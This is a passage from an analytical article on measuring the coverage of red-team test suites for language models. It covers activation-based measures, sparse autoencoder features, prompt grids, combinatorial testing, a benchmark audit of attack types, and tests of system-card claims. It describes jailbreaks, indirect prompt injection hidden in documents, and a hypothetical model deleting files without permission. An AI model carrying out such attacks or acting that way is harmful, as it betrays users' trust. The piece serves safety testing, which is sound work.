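| A request for help with faking product reviews | 7.6 | 3.1 | 0.4 | −6.0 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
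| The same request in other words | 7.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | −5.7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| A request for a soup recipe | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| A jailbreak that combines fraud with threats | 5.5 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 0.2 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

The paraphrase and the recipe add nothing, while the jailbreak adds one direction and two pairs.

Two of the other measures also treat directions one at a time. Top-K Feature Coverage is the share of directions that score among the two highest for at least one prompt. Feature Intensity Coverage divides each direction's range into ten sections and is the share of sections reached. The last two measures group calibration prompts with similar scores into 32 clusters, then match each test prompt to its nearest cluster. Semantic Cluster Coverage is the share of clusters matched to at least one test prompt, and Cluster Boundary Coverage counts only clusters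 where at least one of the matched prompts lies far from the center.

All six have a definite total, never fall when a tester adds a prompt, and don't depend on the order of the prompts. Kim and colleagues found that the variance-based measure NLC lacks these properties.

### What the experiments found

Wei and colleagues set three principles for a coverage measure in safety testing. Paraphrases of prompts already in the suite should not raise the measure, nor should harmless prompts, and prompts that get the model to do harm should raise it most.

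Wei and colleagues tested the principles on Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5, three chat models with about 7 billion weights each. The harmful prompts came from the benchmarks SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in 10 categories. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They started with a plain suite of harmful prompts, added one of four kinds of prompt, and measured the change in coverage. For comparison, they averaged five neuron-based measures, including neuron coverage and NLC.

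| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron measures, SorryBench | Neuron measures, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +11.0% | +8.8% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +6.7% | +7.8% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +2.7% | +21.6% | +43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +17.9% | +9.6% | +12.9% |

The RACC columns give the average change over its six measures. RACC succeeded most clearly with harmless prompts. Adding them hardly raised its scores but raised the neuron measures more than any other addition did. When harmless prompts replaced part of the suite instead, RACC fell by 5 percent on SorryBench and 10 percent on ORBench, while the neuron average rose by 17 and 30 percent. Plain neuron coverage contributed almost nothing to that rise, because the original suites had already brought it to 99 or 100 percent. Most of the rise came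 from measures that track the most active neurons or sort activation values into buckets.

RACC did less well at ignoring paraphrases. On ORBench, paraphrases raised its average more than half as much as new harmful prompts did, and they raised Top-K Feature Coverage by 15 percent, the same as new prompts.

The evidence for the third principle is weak. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised Safety Feature Coverage by 5.0 percent, and other harmful prompts raised it by 5.2 percent. The paper's four sets of results for Vicuna on SorryBench with the default settings also disagree. In three, jailbreaks raised the average of the six measures by 0.0, 0.3 and 4.4 percentage points more than other harmful prompts did. In the fourth, they raised it by 3.0 points less.

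That fourth set comes from a check on whether the results depend on settings such as the threshold. Wei and colleagues write that, for the three measures that treat directions one at a time, jailbreaks consistently raised coverage more than other harmful prompts did. But in their tables, jailbreaks raised it more in only 1 of 18 settings for those three measures, and in 4 of 36 for all six.

A fixed threshold also suits some models better than others. Qwen's plain suites already had a Safety Feature Coverage of 99 or 100 percent, so the score could barely rise. Wei and colleagues propose a version that derives its thresholds from the calibration set, which should help, but they report its results only for Vicuna.

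RACC measured variety much better than the neuron average did. Wei and colleagues built suites of 100 prompts from two, five or ten categories of ORBench. RACC scores were 21 percent higher for the five-category suites than for the two-category suites, and 52 percent higher for the ten-category suites than for the two-category suites, while the neuron average barely changed.

Wei and colleagues also used RACC to select prompts from a pool in which half the prompts were paraphrases or harmless. They ranked batches by how much each would add to coverage and took the top half. With RACC, about 70 percent of the selected prompts were useful on SorryBench and 67 percent on ORBench, compared with 25 and 38 percent with the neuron measures. Picking at random would give about 50 percent, so RACC helped and the neuron measures were worse than no guidance.

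### Harms outside the calibration set

RACC's units come from harms that somebody has already thought of. Suppose a calibration set contains requests about fraud, weapons and harassment, but the model also tends to delete files without permission when it works on somebody's computer. No calibration prompt involves that behavior, so there is no reason to expect any of the 64 directions to represent it, and a test suite could cover all 64 without ever testing for it.

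The second principle makes this worse. A request to tidy up a folder is harmless, so a measure that ignores harmless prompts doesn't count it, even if the request leads the model to delete the wrong files. The principle suits tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is what Wei and colleagues mean by safety testing, but not a search for unsafe behavior in general.

Wei and colleagues divided the ten ORBench categories into five pairs and built a calibration set from each pair. They then scored suites of 100 prompts, with each suite drawn from two categories. A suite's RACC average was 10 percent lower when one of its categories was missing from the calibration set than when both were present, and 25 percent lower when both were missing. The two cluster-based measures fell by more than 40 percent when both were missing. The neuron average showed no such pattern.

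They take this as evidence that RACC measures the specific concepts it was calibrated on rather than just detecting unusual prompts. That is reasonable, and the suites from missing categories still kept three quarters of the score, so the directions also respond to harms beyond the ones that produced them. But the experiment also confirms the objection, because a team that explores harms missing from the calibration set gets a lower score than a team that stays with the familiar ones.

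A second experiment varied the size of the calibration set. Ten prompts were too few to tell jailbreaks from paraphrases, but 20 restored most of the expected order, and more prompts made the differences clearer. So a tester doesn't need a large calibration set. But enlarging the set doesn't answer the objection about which harms it includes, because a larger sample from the same categories leaves out the same harms. The size also limits the total, because *n* prompts differ from their average along at most *n* − 1 directions. Twenty prompts can therefore supply at most 19 if each contributes one list of activations.

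When somebody discovers a new harm, a tester can add it to the calibration set. The analysis then produces a new set of directions, so coverage will probably change for every suite tested so far.

### Coverage and attack success

In software testing, a line of code counts as covered whether the test that runs it passes or fails. Under the third principle, however, coverage should be higher when an attack succeeds. Suppose a red team runs 500 prompts and 100 of them succeed, and the developer then repairs the model so that none do. The same 500 prompts test the repaired model just as thoroughly, but a measure that rises with successful attacks would give them a lower score. A low score could then mean either a poor test suite or a safe model.

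RACC's formulas partly avoid this confusion because they use only the activations that a prompt produces, not a judge's verdict. But Wei and colleagues do consider attack success when they decide what makes a good measure, since they prefer one that scores successful jailbreaks above other harmful prompts. If coverage isn't meant to measure attack success, it matters little that the difference between those scores is small and unstable.

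A link between coverage and attack success could still help testers search for attacks. Wei and colleagues built a pool of attacks on SorryBench in which 70 percent had failed, and picked batches by how much they added to coverage. After half the batches, they had about 110 to 115 successful attacks and had reached 37 or 38 of the 44 categories using RACC, compared with 89 attacks and 33 categories using the neuron measures. This is good evidence that RACC can help a team decide which attacks to look at first. It is much weaker evidence about what the team has missed, because every attack in the pool came from the benchmark's own categories.

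### Directions and concepts

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and these directions need not correspond to concepts. If the fraud prompts in a calibration set are long and the violence prompts are short, the first direction may partly reflect prompt length.

RACC's calibration set contains only harmful prompts, so subtracting their average also removes the harmfulness they share. The remaining directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, which may be why RACC responds so well to variety. These directions may not include the one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

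Wei and colleagues list five of the first ten directions for Vicuna, with the highest-scoring prompts for each, to show that the directions are meaningful. They label them deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the prompts fit the labels. But the examples for each direction also share their wording. Both examples for sexual content begin with "Explain the concept of", and both for violence ask how to make a weapon at home. Each direction could reflect the topic, the phrasing or both. Testing prompts on the same topics with different wording could separate the two.

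Some high-scoring prompts aren't harmful. The prompt that added most to Pairwise Concept Coverage was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It scored above the threshold on 24 directions, so it covered 276 of the 2,016 pairs of directions. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the prompt touching on privacy, hacking and deception at once. That may be right, but a prompt can touch on all three without testing whether the model will do anything unsafe.

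Safety Feature Coverage also depends on an arbitrary choice of sign. A direction and its exact opposite describe the same line, and principal component analysis can return either one. Wei and colleagues describe a score as a magnitude, but their formula can give negative numbers, which never pass the threshold. In the invented example above, the request about fake reviews scores −6 on direction 4. If the software had returned the opposite direction, the score would be +6, and Safety Feature Coverage for the four prompts would be 75 percent instead of 50. Ignoring the sign would solve this, but it would count prompts at opposite ends of a direction as examples of the same concept, even if one end were fraud and the other violence.

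### Coverage with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder offers a different way to find internal concepts. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, of which only a few are above zero at any time. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe the usual design. An encoder turns the activations x into features z, and a decoder uses z to build an approximation x̂ of the original. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

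‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the error in the approximation. The second penalizes feature activity, and λ sets how heavily. The autoencoder therefore has to describe each text with few features, and many of the features it learns respond to something recognizable, such as dogs or the Golden Gate Bridge.

Sparse autoencoders have two advantages over RACC's directions. They can have many more features than neurons, often tens of thousands, so each feature can be more specific. They also usually learn from general text, so their features aren't limited to a list of known harms.

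Li and colleagues define a coverage measure on these features, called Feature Activation Coverage. A language model first picks out the features relevant to a task. A text activates a feature if the feature exceeds a threshold on at least one of the text's tokens. Coverage is the number of relevant features that the dataset under examination activates, divided by the number that a large reference collection of texts activates.

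The formula has a small flaw, which is that it counts features the reference collection does not activate. Suppose ten features are relevant and the reference collection activates eight of them. A dataset that activates six of those eight, plus the two that the reference collection missed, scores 8/8, or 100 percent, although it misses two of the reference collection's features. Counting only the features that both activate would give 6/8, or 75 percent.

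Li and colleagues built the measure to choose training data, not to test safety. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with how well models performed after training on the data. They also had a language model write texts for each missing feature and kept those that activated it. Training on 2,000 such examples worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method. A red team could write test prompts in the same way, and a list of missing features would be more informative than a percentage. But data that improves a model in training does not necessarily expose its failures.

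Selecting the relevant features also brings back the problem of known harms. If a red team keeps only the features that a language model labels as related to safety, it may leave out those involved in a failure nobody has foreseen. Keeping all the features avoids this, but then texts on unrelated topics, such as soup and football, also raise coverage.

### A total that depends on the autoencoder

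Even if a team keeps every feature, the percentage depends heavily on which autoencoder it uses. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) studied how to make models write about a chosen topic by raising particular features. They needed to know which features ordinary text activates, so they measured the share of features that Wikipedia passages activated at least once.

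| Model | Features in the autoencoder (approximate) | Share activated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 72% |
| GPT-2 small | 128,000 | 39% |
| Pythia-70M | 32,000 | 26–36% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 65,000 | 35% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16,000 | 97% |

For GPT-2, the larger autoencoder nearly halved the percentage of features activated, although the number activated rose from about 23,000 to about 50,000. Only the tool for describing the model's activations had changed.

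Coverage also varied with the layer and the amount of text. With thousands of prompts, several autoencoders for a model's first layer reached more than 99 percent coverage, while those for deeper layers reached less with similar numbers of prompts. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the deeper ones contain features that activate very rarely or never. A tester cannot easily tell whether an uncovered feature is rare, and so may be a real gap in the test suite, or never activates, like a line of code that no input can reach. Features that never activate keep coverage below 100 percent however good the tests are.

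A more basic problem is that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different lists of features. Training starts from random numbers, which are set by a seed. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that changing only the seed led to substantially different features, according to the summary in Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. The units used to measure coverage therefore depend partly on chance.

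Ghosh and colleagues trained autoencoders for three language models on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million. They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as a match only if the two encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and the two decoder directions did too (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

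For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 percent of features matched those in the reference autoencoder at 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did at 50 million. For another type, 28 and 47 percent matched. Yet the smaller autoencoders often reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the reference did. In one loosely aligned pair, the smaller autoencoder's feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer and other diseases, while the reference's feature responded to mathematical expressions and code. A tester using the smaller autoencoder might conclude that a test suite had covered a medical concept, but the reference had no closely matching feature to count.

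Other research suggests the instability is less serious for some purposes. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and co-authors, which found that the features that change with the seed carry little information and fall within groups of directions that do reappear. The autoencoders may be describing the same region of activations with different axes, much as one can locate a point on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest.

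A coverage percentage still depends on the choice of axes. Suppose a prompt produces an activity of 6 due north and none due east, and the threshold for covering a feature is 4. If the two features are north and east, the prompt covers one of them, or 50 percent. If they are northeast and northwest, the same activity scores about 4.2 on each, so the prompt covers both, or 100 percent.

Feature coverage is still useful to a team that keeps one autoencoder for one model. The team can compare this month's suite with last month's because the list of features stays fixed, even if another list would have been equally good. But it cannot compare its percentage with that of a team that trained a different autoencoder, and 90 percent coverage doesn't mean that the suite has reached 90 percent of the model's concepts.

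Neurons at least come with the model, so their number doesn't depend on a second round of training. They may also be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes work by the company Goodfire, which found that most of the neurons it examined had a single identifiable role. If this holds for other models, it weakens the case for replacing neurons with learned features. Neuron coverage would still be a poor measure of safety testing, though, because a neuron with a clear role may have nothing to do with safety.

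A complete and stable list of a model's concepts would provide the total against which to measure coverage, but researchers have found it hard to explain a network completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that over the past year the team has turned to research that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models.

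Neither team has given up on looking inside models. One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their activations directly is more important. A monitor can be useful if it reliably detects one kind of bad behavior, but measuring coverage requires a list of everything there is to test, including concepts nobody has thought to look for.

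## Coverage of the kinds of input that testers can write

Testers can also write the list of units themselves. They choose a few features of a prompt, such as the harm it asks for, its writing style and its language, and list the values that each feature can take. Each combination of values, such as fraud, slang and French, is a cell. Coverage is the share of cells for which the test suite contains at least one prompt. A less strict measure is the share of individual values that appear in at least one prompt.

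A list of input kinds doesn't depend on the inside of a model, so testers can use the same one for a rival's model or for next year's version. Its gaps are also easy to act on, because testers can tell which prompt to write next from an empty cell for fraud in French, but not from an uncovered neuron. Its weakness is that the total used to calculate coverage depends only on the testers' judgment about which harms or styles to list.

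### ASTRAL

Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, present a tool that generates prompts from a list of this kind. They built it partly because existing collections of unsafe prompts were lopsided. One of these, BeaverTails, had 839 entries about drugs and mentioned fentanyl only once. ASTRAL's list has three features:

- 14 categories of harm, including animal abuse, financial crime, self-harm and terrorism
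- six writing styles: slang, uncommon dialects, technical terms, role-play, misspellings and questions
- five persuasion techniques: citing evidence, citing experts, citing authorities, misrepresenting facts and appealing to logic

That makes 14 × 6 × 5 = 420 cells. The language model GPT-3.5 writes three prompts for each cell, or 1,260 in all, and also judges the responses. Its input includes 20 prompts per category that have already produced unsafe responses. In two of the tool's three versions, the input also includes examples of each style and technique. The third version adds a web search for recent news.

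Ugarte and colleagues tried ASTRAL on seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. For comparison, they drew 1,260 prompts from BeaverTails, 90 for each category. On five of the seven models, at least two versions of ASTRAL found more than twice as many failures as the BeaverTails prompts did. On the other two, the best version found 22 and 31 percent more. The version with web search found 1,126 failures across the seven models, or about 13 percent of responses.

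These results don't show that coverage caused the improvement. Both sets of prompts were balanced across the 14 categories, so category balance can't explain the difference. The variety of styles and techniques might explain it, but ASTRAL's prompts were also modeled on earlier successes, which could have made them stronger in any cell. Every version filled all 420 cells, so the experiment didn't compare high coverage with low coverage. A fairer test would use one generator to write two suites of the same size, one spread over all the cells and the other concentrated in a few.

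The breakdown by feature is more informative. With web search, role-play was the most effective style on five of the seven models. Requests about drugs and weapons, financial crime, misinformation and terrorism caused many failures, while those about child abuse or discrimination caused few. No persuasion technique stood out across the models, yet including all five multiplies the number of cells by five. A tester who dropped them would need 252 prompts instead of 1,260 to have three for every cell.

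A grid can also have a prompt in every cell and still leave some cells untested. The examples that Ugarte and colleagues publish include a question about how communities can prevent cruelty to animals and a request for ways to discipline a child without abuse. Each fills a cell, but neither tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, because a model should answer both.

The judge also makes errors. In a check on 706 responses, it flagged about 2.4 percent of the safe ones as unsafe, or about 30 in every 1,260. One version of ASTRAL found only 21 failures in Llama 2, so most or all of them could be false alarms.

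### Covering combinations

ASTRAL can fill every cell because it has only 420. Testing in ten languages would raise the number to 4,200, and each further feature would multiply it again. Combinatorial testing keeps the number of tests down by covering every combination of two, three, or some other small number *t* of values, instead of every full combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines *t*-way coverage as the share of valid *t*-way combinations that appear in at least one test.

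With *n* features of *v* values each, the total number of *t*-way combinations is C(n, t) × vᵗ, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose *t* features out of *n*. For four features of five values each, the totals are:

| Combinations of | Total | Covered by one prompt | Fewest prompts that cover all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | 6 × 25 = 150 | 6 | 25 |
| Three values | 4 × 125 = 500 | 4 | 125 |
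| Four values | 625 | 1 | 625 |

Each prompt has four values, which form six pairs, so 25 prompts can cover all 150 pairs only if no pair repeats. The design below covers each pair exactly once. Each entry is one prompt, the letters A to E stand for five persuasion techniques, and the numbers 1 to 5 stand for five languages.

| | Slang | Technical terms | Role-play | Misspellings | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
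| Fraud | A1 | B3 | C5 | D2 | E4 |
| Drugs | B2 | C4 | D1 | E3 | A5 |
| Violence | C3 | D5 | E2 | A4 | B1 |
| Privacy | D4 | E1 | A3 | B5 | C2 |
| Hate speech | E5 | A2 | B4 | C1 | D3 |

Each letter and each number appears once in every row and once in every column, and each letter-number pair appears exactly once in the square. If a model fails whenever somebody asks about fraud in language 3, the prompt B3 in the first row will expose the failure.

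But if the model fails only when a request about fraud in language 3 also uses role-play, the suite misses the failure despite its 100 percent pairwise coverage, because the only prompt that combines fraud with role-play is in language 5. Each prompt covers four three-way combinations, so the 25 prompts cover at most 100 of the 500, or 20 percent.

For ASTRAL's list, 84 prompts could cover every pair, compared with 420 for every cell. The tool allows such a selection, although Ugarte and colleagues ran the full grid. The reduction grows quickly with the number of features. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10²⁰ possible settings. They estimate that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of four values.

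### How many features a failure needs

The case for combinatorial testing depends on most failures needing only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn and colleagues gathered the evidence for this in ordinary software. In 109 recalls of medical devices with enough detail to analyze, 97 percent of the flaws needed no more than two conditions, and the most complex needed four. In an early web browser and a web server, more than 70 percent of documented failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. But testing pairs of conditions exposed only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface of a NASA planning system.

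NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, calls this pattern the interaction rule and has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors. If that held for language models, a test suite that covered all six-way combinations of the listed features would be close to exhaustive for those features.

Kuhn and colleagues state a second assumption that is harder to apply to language models. When an input has too many possible values to test them all, testers divide the values into classes and try one from each. This works only if the program treats all members of a class alike. A thermostat may do so for temperatures between 10 and 20 degrees. But a class such as "requests about fraud written in slang" has endless members, and a model may refuse one and help with the next.

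Research on other kinds of error suggests that a single prompt represents its class poorly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questions made by filling templates with every possible value. The models' failures were concentrated on a few values, so a tester who tried one value per template would usually miss them.

Studies of how networks combine parts of their input give mixed support to the premise. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that a small number of word combinations account for most of a language model's output on a given prompt. That resembles the interaction rule, but the important combinations changed when the same question appeared in an equivalent template. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks give more weight to combinations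 of very few or very many input variables than to those in between. If the same were true of features such as style and language, six-way testing would miss the combinations of very many features. But a style is a property of a whole prompt, so findings about individual input variables may not apply to it.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to red teaming. They gave several methods two hours each to find unsafe responses from six language models. Random testing and four-way combinatorial testing both used a list of eight features, while ASTRAL used its original three. STELLAR also used the eight features, but concentrated on combinations that the judge had scored as least safe. To compare variety, they grouped similar failures into clusters and took equal-sized samples of each method's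 failures.

| Method | Average number of failures | Share of clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77 | 65% |
| Four-way combinations | 83 | 61% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |

Choosing four-way combinations carefully was thus hardly better than choosing values at random. This is consistent with the premise, because random testing covers small combinations too. A run contained about 900 tests. If a list has 14 harms and six styles, the chance that 900 random prompts all miss a particular pair of harm and style is about 1 in 50,000. If most failures needed only two features, both methods would find them. But the two methods would also perform about equally if failures depended mainly on details of wording that no feature describes.

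The results differed for an assistant that controls car functions such as windows and seat heating. Four-way testing found more than twice as many failures as random testing, but it reached only 28 percent of the clusters, while random testing reached 54 percent. Covering combinations may therefore expose more failures without exposing more kinds of failure.

Testers could check the premise directly by taking a prompt that causes a failure, changing its features one at a time, and finding the smallest set of feature values that still causes the failure. They would have to write many prompts for each set and run each prompt repeatedly, because a single refusal could be due to the wording or to chance.

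### An audit of public benchmarks

Testers can also use a list of input types to find what other people's tests leave out. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used one to audit public benchmarks, which are shared test suites for comparing models. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers on language model security, published between 2023 and 2026. They then merged these mentions into 2,521 distinct groups, because researchers name attacks inconsistently. One well-known method, which automatically searches for a string of characters to add to a prompt, appears under 29 names across 376 papers.

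Iyer and colleagues then sorted the attacks into a tree of categories with 507 end points, or leaves. Papers in the collection describe attacks for 401 of these. The team added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by reasoning about what an attacker might try, such as hiding instructions in a calendar invitation.

Finally, they placed each leaf in a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's targets: getting harmful text out of the model, making it take unauthorized actions, extracting private information, and disrupting the service. The columns are techniques, each defined by the defense it gets around. Indirect injection, for example, hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for somebody else.

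The audit covered three main benchmarks. HarmBench (H in the table) tests whether attacks can get harmful output from a model. InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A) test whether indirect injection can misdirect models that use tools. The numbers are leaves. An asterisk marks partial coverage, meaning the benchmark includes only a few methods of that kind.

| Target | Instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images or audio | Indirect injection | Model internals |
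|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 78 H* | 108 H | 125 H | 53 H* | 0 | 13 |
| Unauthorized actions | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 I, A | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 I, A | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25 percent), or 4 (17 percent) without the two partial cells. Three more benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues checked add no new cells. The paper says that none of the first three benchmarks overlap. HarmBench shares no cell with the other two, but the paper's own tables put InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two cells.

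The 25 percent figure counts every cell equally. Weighting cells by their leaves gives 81 percent, because the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves. Counting only the four targets gives 75 percent, because the benchmarks reach three of them. Iyer and colleagues argue against weighting by leaves because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have published about an area, not how dangerous it is. That is a good objection to the 81 percent, but counting cells equally gives an obscure technique the same importance as a common one.

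None of the six benchmarks tests service disruption, whichever method of counting is used. Published attacks of this kind have made models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly. The benchmarks judge only the content of responses, so a correct but extremely expensive response would pass. Adding more prompts wouldn't help unless testers also measured cost and time. The audit covers only public benchmarks, and companies may test for such attacks privately.

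The matrix also has gaps. Its list of leaves was drawn from 932 papers and extended by experts, but according to the table, no leaf describes using indirect injection to extract private information, an attack that two well-known benchmarks already tested. Iyer and colleagues call this cell a gap in the literature they collected.

Experts agree fairly well with each other on how to classify attacks, and so do models, especially when the categories are broad. Two experts independently classified 115 attacks, and Iyer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify 200 attacks that Gemini had already classified.

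| Level | Two experts agree | Two models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf (507) | 70% | 63% |
| Cell of the matrix (24) | 86% | 80.5% |
| Target (4) | not given | 94.5% |

Disagreement about a third of the leaves would make coverage by leaf unreliable. It matters less for the audit, because Iyer and colleagues assigned benchmarks to cells by reading the benchmarks' documentation. They also checked an independent survey for attacks missing from the tree. Their collection lacked 18 of the survey's 26 relevant papers, but the tree already included the techniques from all 18.

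The audit also gives some idea of how quickly such a list goes out of date. In 18.4 percent of mentions, a paper presented the attack as its own invention. This novelty rate fell from 27 percent in the second half of 2023 to 15 percent a year later, then rose every half-year, reaching 20 percent in the first half of 2026. Iyer and colleagues describe it as stable at around 18 percent and conclude that about a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the tree.

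The measurement does not fully support the conclusion. A new attack often fits an existing leaf. For example, the leaf for altered images holds 126 attacks. The rate also depends on how often papers mention old attacks. Counting each group once, 1,133 of the 2,521 attacks (45 percent) are new. Because researchers prefer to publish new attacks, neither figure is an estimate of the discovery probability, the chance that a red team's next test reveals a new failure type. Still, papers from the first half of 2026 alone introduced about 350 attacks, so a list from 2024 probably does not describe current attacks well.

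### The developer's own claims

Testers can list what the developer says the model does instead of listing attacks. Developers publish system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) treats each safety claim in a system card as a coverage unit. A test suite covers a claim if at least one of its prompts would produce evidence for or against that claim.

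The study covered the system cards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three areas: mental health and self-harm, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias. Software flagged 178 statements as possible safety claims, and three researchers judged that 56 of them were. Only 29 of the 56 could be tested with prompts. Most of the others concerned the model's internals or an evaluation that outsiders can't repeat.

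Moshood and colleagues then took 97 harmful requests from the benchmark SORRY-Bench and decided which claims each request tested. The requests covered 17 of the 29 testable claims, or 59 percent. The benchmark includes all three areas, so counting by area would have given 100 percent coverage.

For 11 of the claims, compliance with a harmful request would be evidence against the claim. Moshood and colleagues looked for such evidence by automatically generating 1,836 variations of the requests, for instance by paraphrasing them or replacing one social group with another. Both models had refused more than 95 percent of the original requests. On the variations, three automatic judges flagged 312 cases in which a model that had refused the original appeared to comply.

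The researchers confirmed only 19 of the 312, or 6 percent. In 159 cases, the changed request no longer had the original harmful intent. In many others, the model hadn't really complied. They reviewed only the flagged cases, so the judges may also have missed some failures. The 19 confirmed cases contradicted 6 of the 9 claims that the requests covered:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
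| Safety claims | 31 | 25 |
| Testable with prompts | 20 | 9 |
| Testable by checking for refusals | 8 | 3 |
| Of these, covered by a request | 8 | 1 |
| Of these, contradicted | 5 | 1 |

The proportion of contradicted claims is a poor measure of how often the models fail. Four of the five contradicted claims about Claude concern mental health, and a single confirmed response contradicted all four, since one request can test several claims. Six confirmed responses from Claude in the area of harmful content contradicted none of the claims about it.

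The developer's choice of what to claim matters even more. Moshood and colleagues found 21 claims about mental health in the card for Claude, 6 about harmful content and 4 about bias. All 25 claims they found for GPT-5.5 were about harmful content. Their software found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections in the two cards, so the cards may contain more claims. GPT-5.5 had four confirmed failures on requests involving bias, but none counted against it because there was no claim for them to contradict. Developers scored this way could improve their results by making fewer claims.

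One statement in Claude's card shows the difference between reporting a test result and reporting coverage. According to the card, on a benchmark for social bias, the model declines some questions it could have answered but "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". The statement gives the result of one test but doesn't list the kinds of unfair output a tester could look for, so it gives no total against which to measure coverage.

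Matching prompts to claims takes a lot of judgment. Moshood and colleagues count the same statement as contradicted because Claude refused to list slurs against one group but listed slurs against another when the request changed. That is a real failure, but the statement was about answers to a particular set of questions. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which claims a failure to refuse would contradict, with a kappa of 0.46 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

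### Empty cells and filled cells

The main objection to all these lists, as to RACC's calibration set, is that they cover only what their authors thought of. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes the input space of LLM applications as open and unbounded, so nobody can list every kind of input in advance. The objection applies even to filled cells, since a cell counts as covered after one prompt. If one in 20 possible prompts in a cell would make the model fail, a single random prompt would miss the failure 95 percent of the time, and ASTRAL's three prompts would all miss it 86 percent of the time.

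Defenders of lists can reply that an empty cell is informative even when a filled one isn't. The audit by Iyer and colleagues found that six benchmarks had left out service disruption, which would be worth knowing even if every other cell in the matrix were badly defined. Attack success rates couldn't have shown this omission, because a benchmark reports them only for the attacks it includes.

Both points are right, and together they suggest using a list to find omissions, not as a score. A red team can report details that a single percentage hides. The number of prompts and confirmed failures in each cell shows readers where the testing is thin, and the team can also report how many prompts it checked to make sure they belonged in their cells.

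Comparing lists can reveal some of what their authors forgot. ASTRAL evaluates only the text of a response, so its 420 cells belong almost entirely to the first row of Iyer and colleagues' matrix. A suite could cover ASTRAL's whole grid and still leave unauthorized actions and service disruption untested. Moshood and colleagues' method adds another kind of check, because a developer may make a promise that no published attack has challenged. But comparing lists won't reveal a harm that is missing from all of them, which is more likely to happen when their authors have read the same papers.

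## Coverage of distinct failures

If 200 of a red team's prompts succeed, the team may have found 200 different problems with the model or the same one repeatedly. Testers can't tell which from a list of the kinds of input they tried, because the list doesn't show what went wrong. Sorokin and colleagues' tests of a car assistant showed that finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding more kinds of failure.

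Testers can instead count failure types, which are groups of failures they treat as the same. Coverage would then be the share of the model's failure types that they have found. To calculate it, they need a rule for deciding when two failures are the same and the total number of failure types, which nobody knows. In one well-known method, testers replace that total with a grid drawn up in advance and try to fill it with failures.

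### MAP-Elites

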